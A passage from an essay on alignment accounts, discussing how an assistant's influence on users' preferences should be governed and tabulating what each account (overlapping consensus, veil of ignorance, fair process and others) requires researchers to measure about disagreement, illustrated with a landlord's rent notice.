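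Either design influences him, so Kanwal and Tran want alignment to include governing that influence. Among other things, the influence should lead to values he endorses on reflection and should not be manipulative. Researchers would have to follow users over time to check this. If a company decided which changes in its customers counted as improvements, it would also have a power many of them wouldn't want to give it.

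### What each account needs to know about disagreement

Some of these accounts depend on measurements of disagreement, and others need them only for particular questions.

| Account | What researchers would have to measure |
|---|---|
| User's intentions | Nothing for one user; with several users, how their wishes conflict |
| Overlapping consensus | Whether people with different values accept the same principles and apply them in the same way |
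| Veil of ignorance | Nothing about which principles people prefer now |
| Fair process | Whether people who disagree about results accept the process |
| Role norms | Whether the people affected accept the norms |
| Tailoring within limits | How much people disagree about the limits |
| Coexistence | Which disagreements lead to serious conflict |
| Floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness | Nothing for the floor itself; above it, how people weigh the remaining tradeoffs |
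| Governing influence on preferences | How each person's preferences change, more than how people differ |

A single survey question couldn't supply the information all these accounts require. Suppose 60 of 100 people would send the harsh notice if they were owed the rent, but 90 would accept a rule that the assistant must mention a payment plan first. A developer who wanted distribution matching would need the first figure, while one looking for an overlapping consensus would need the second. An assistant trying to do what this landlord wants could ask him and would need neither figure.
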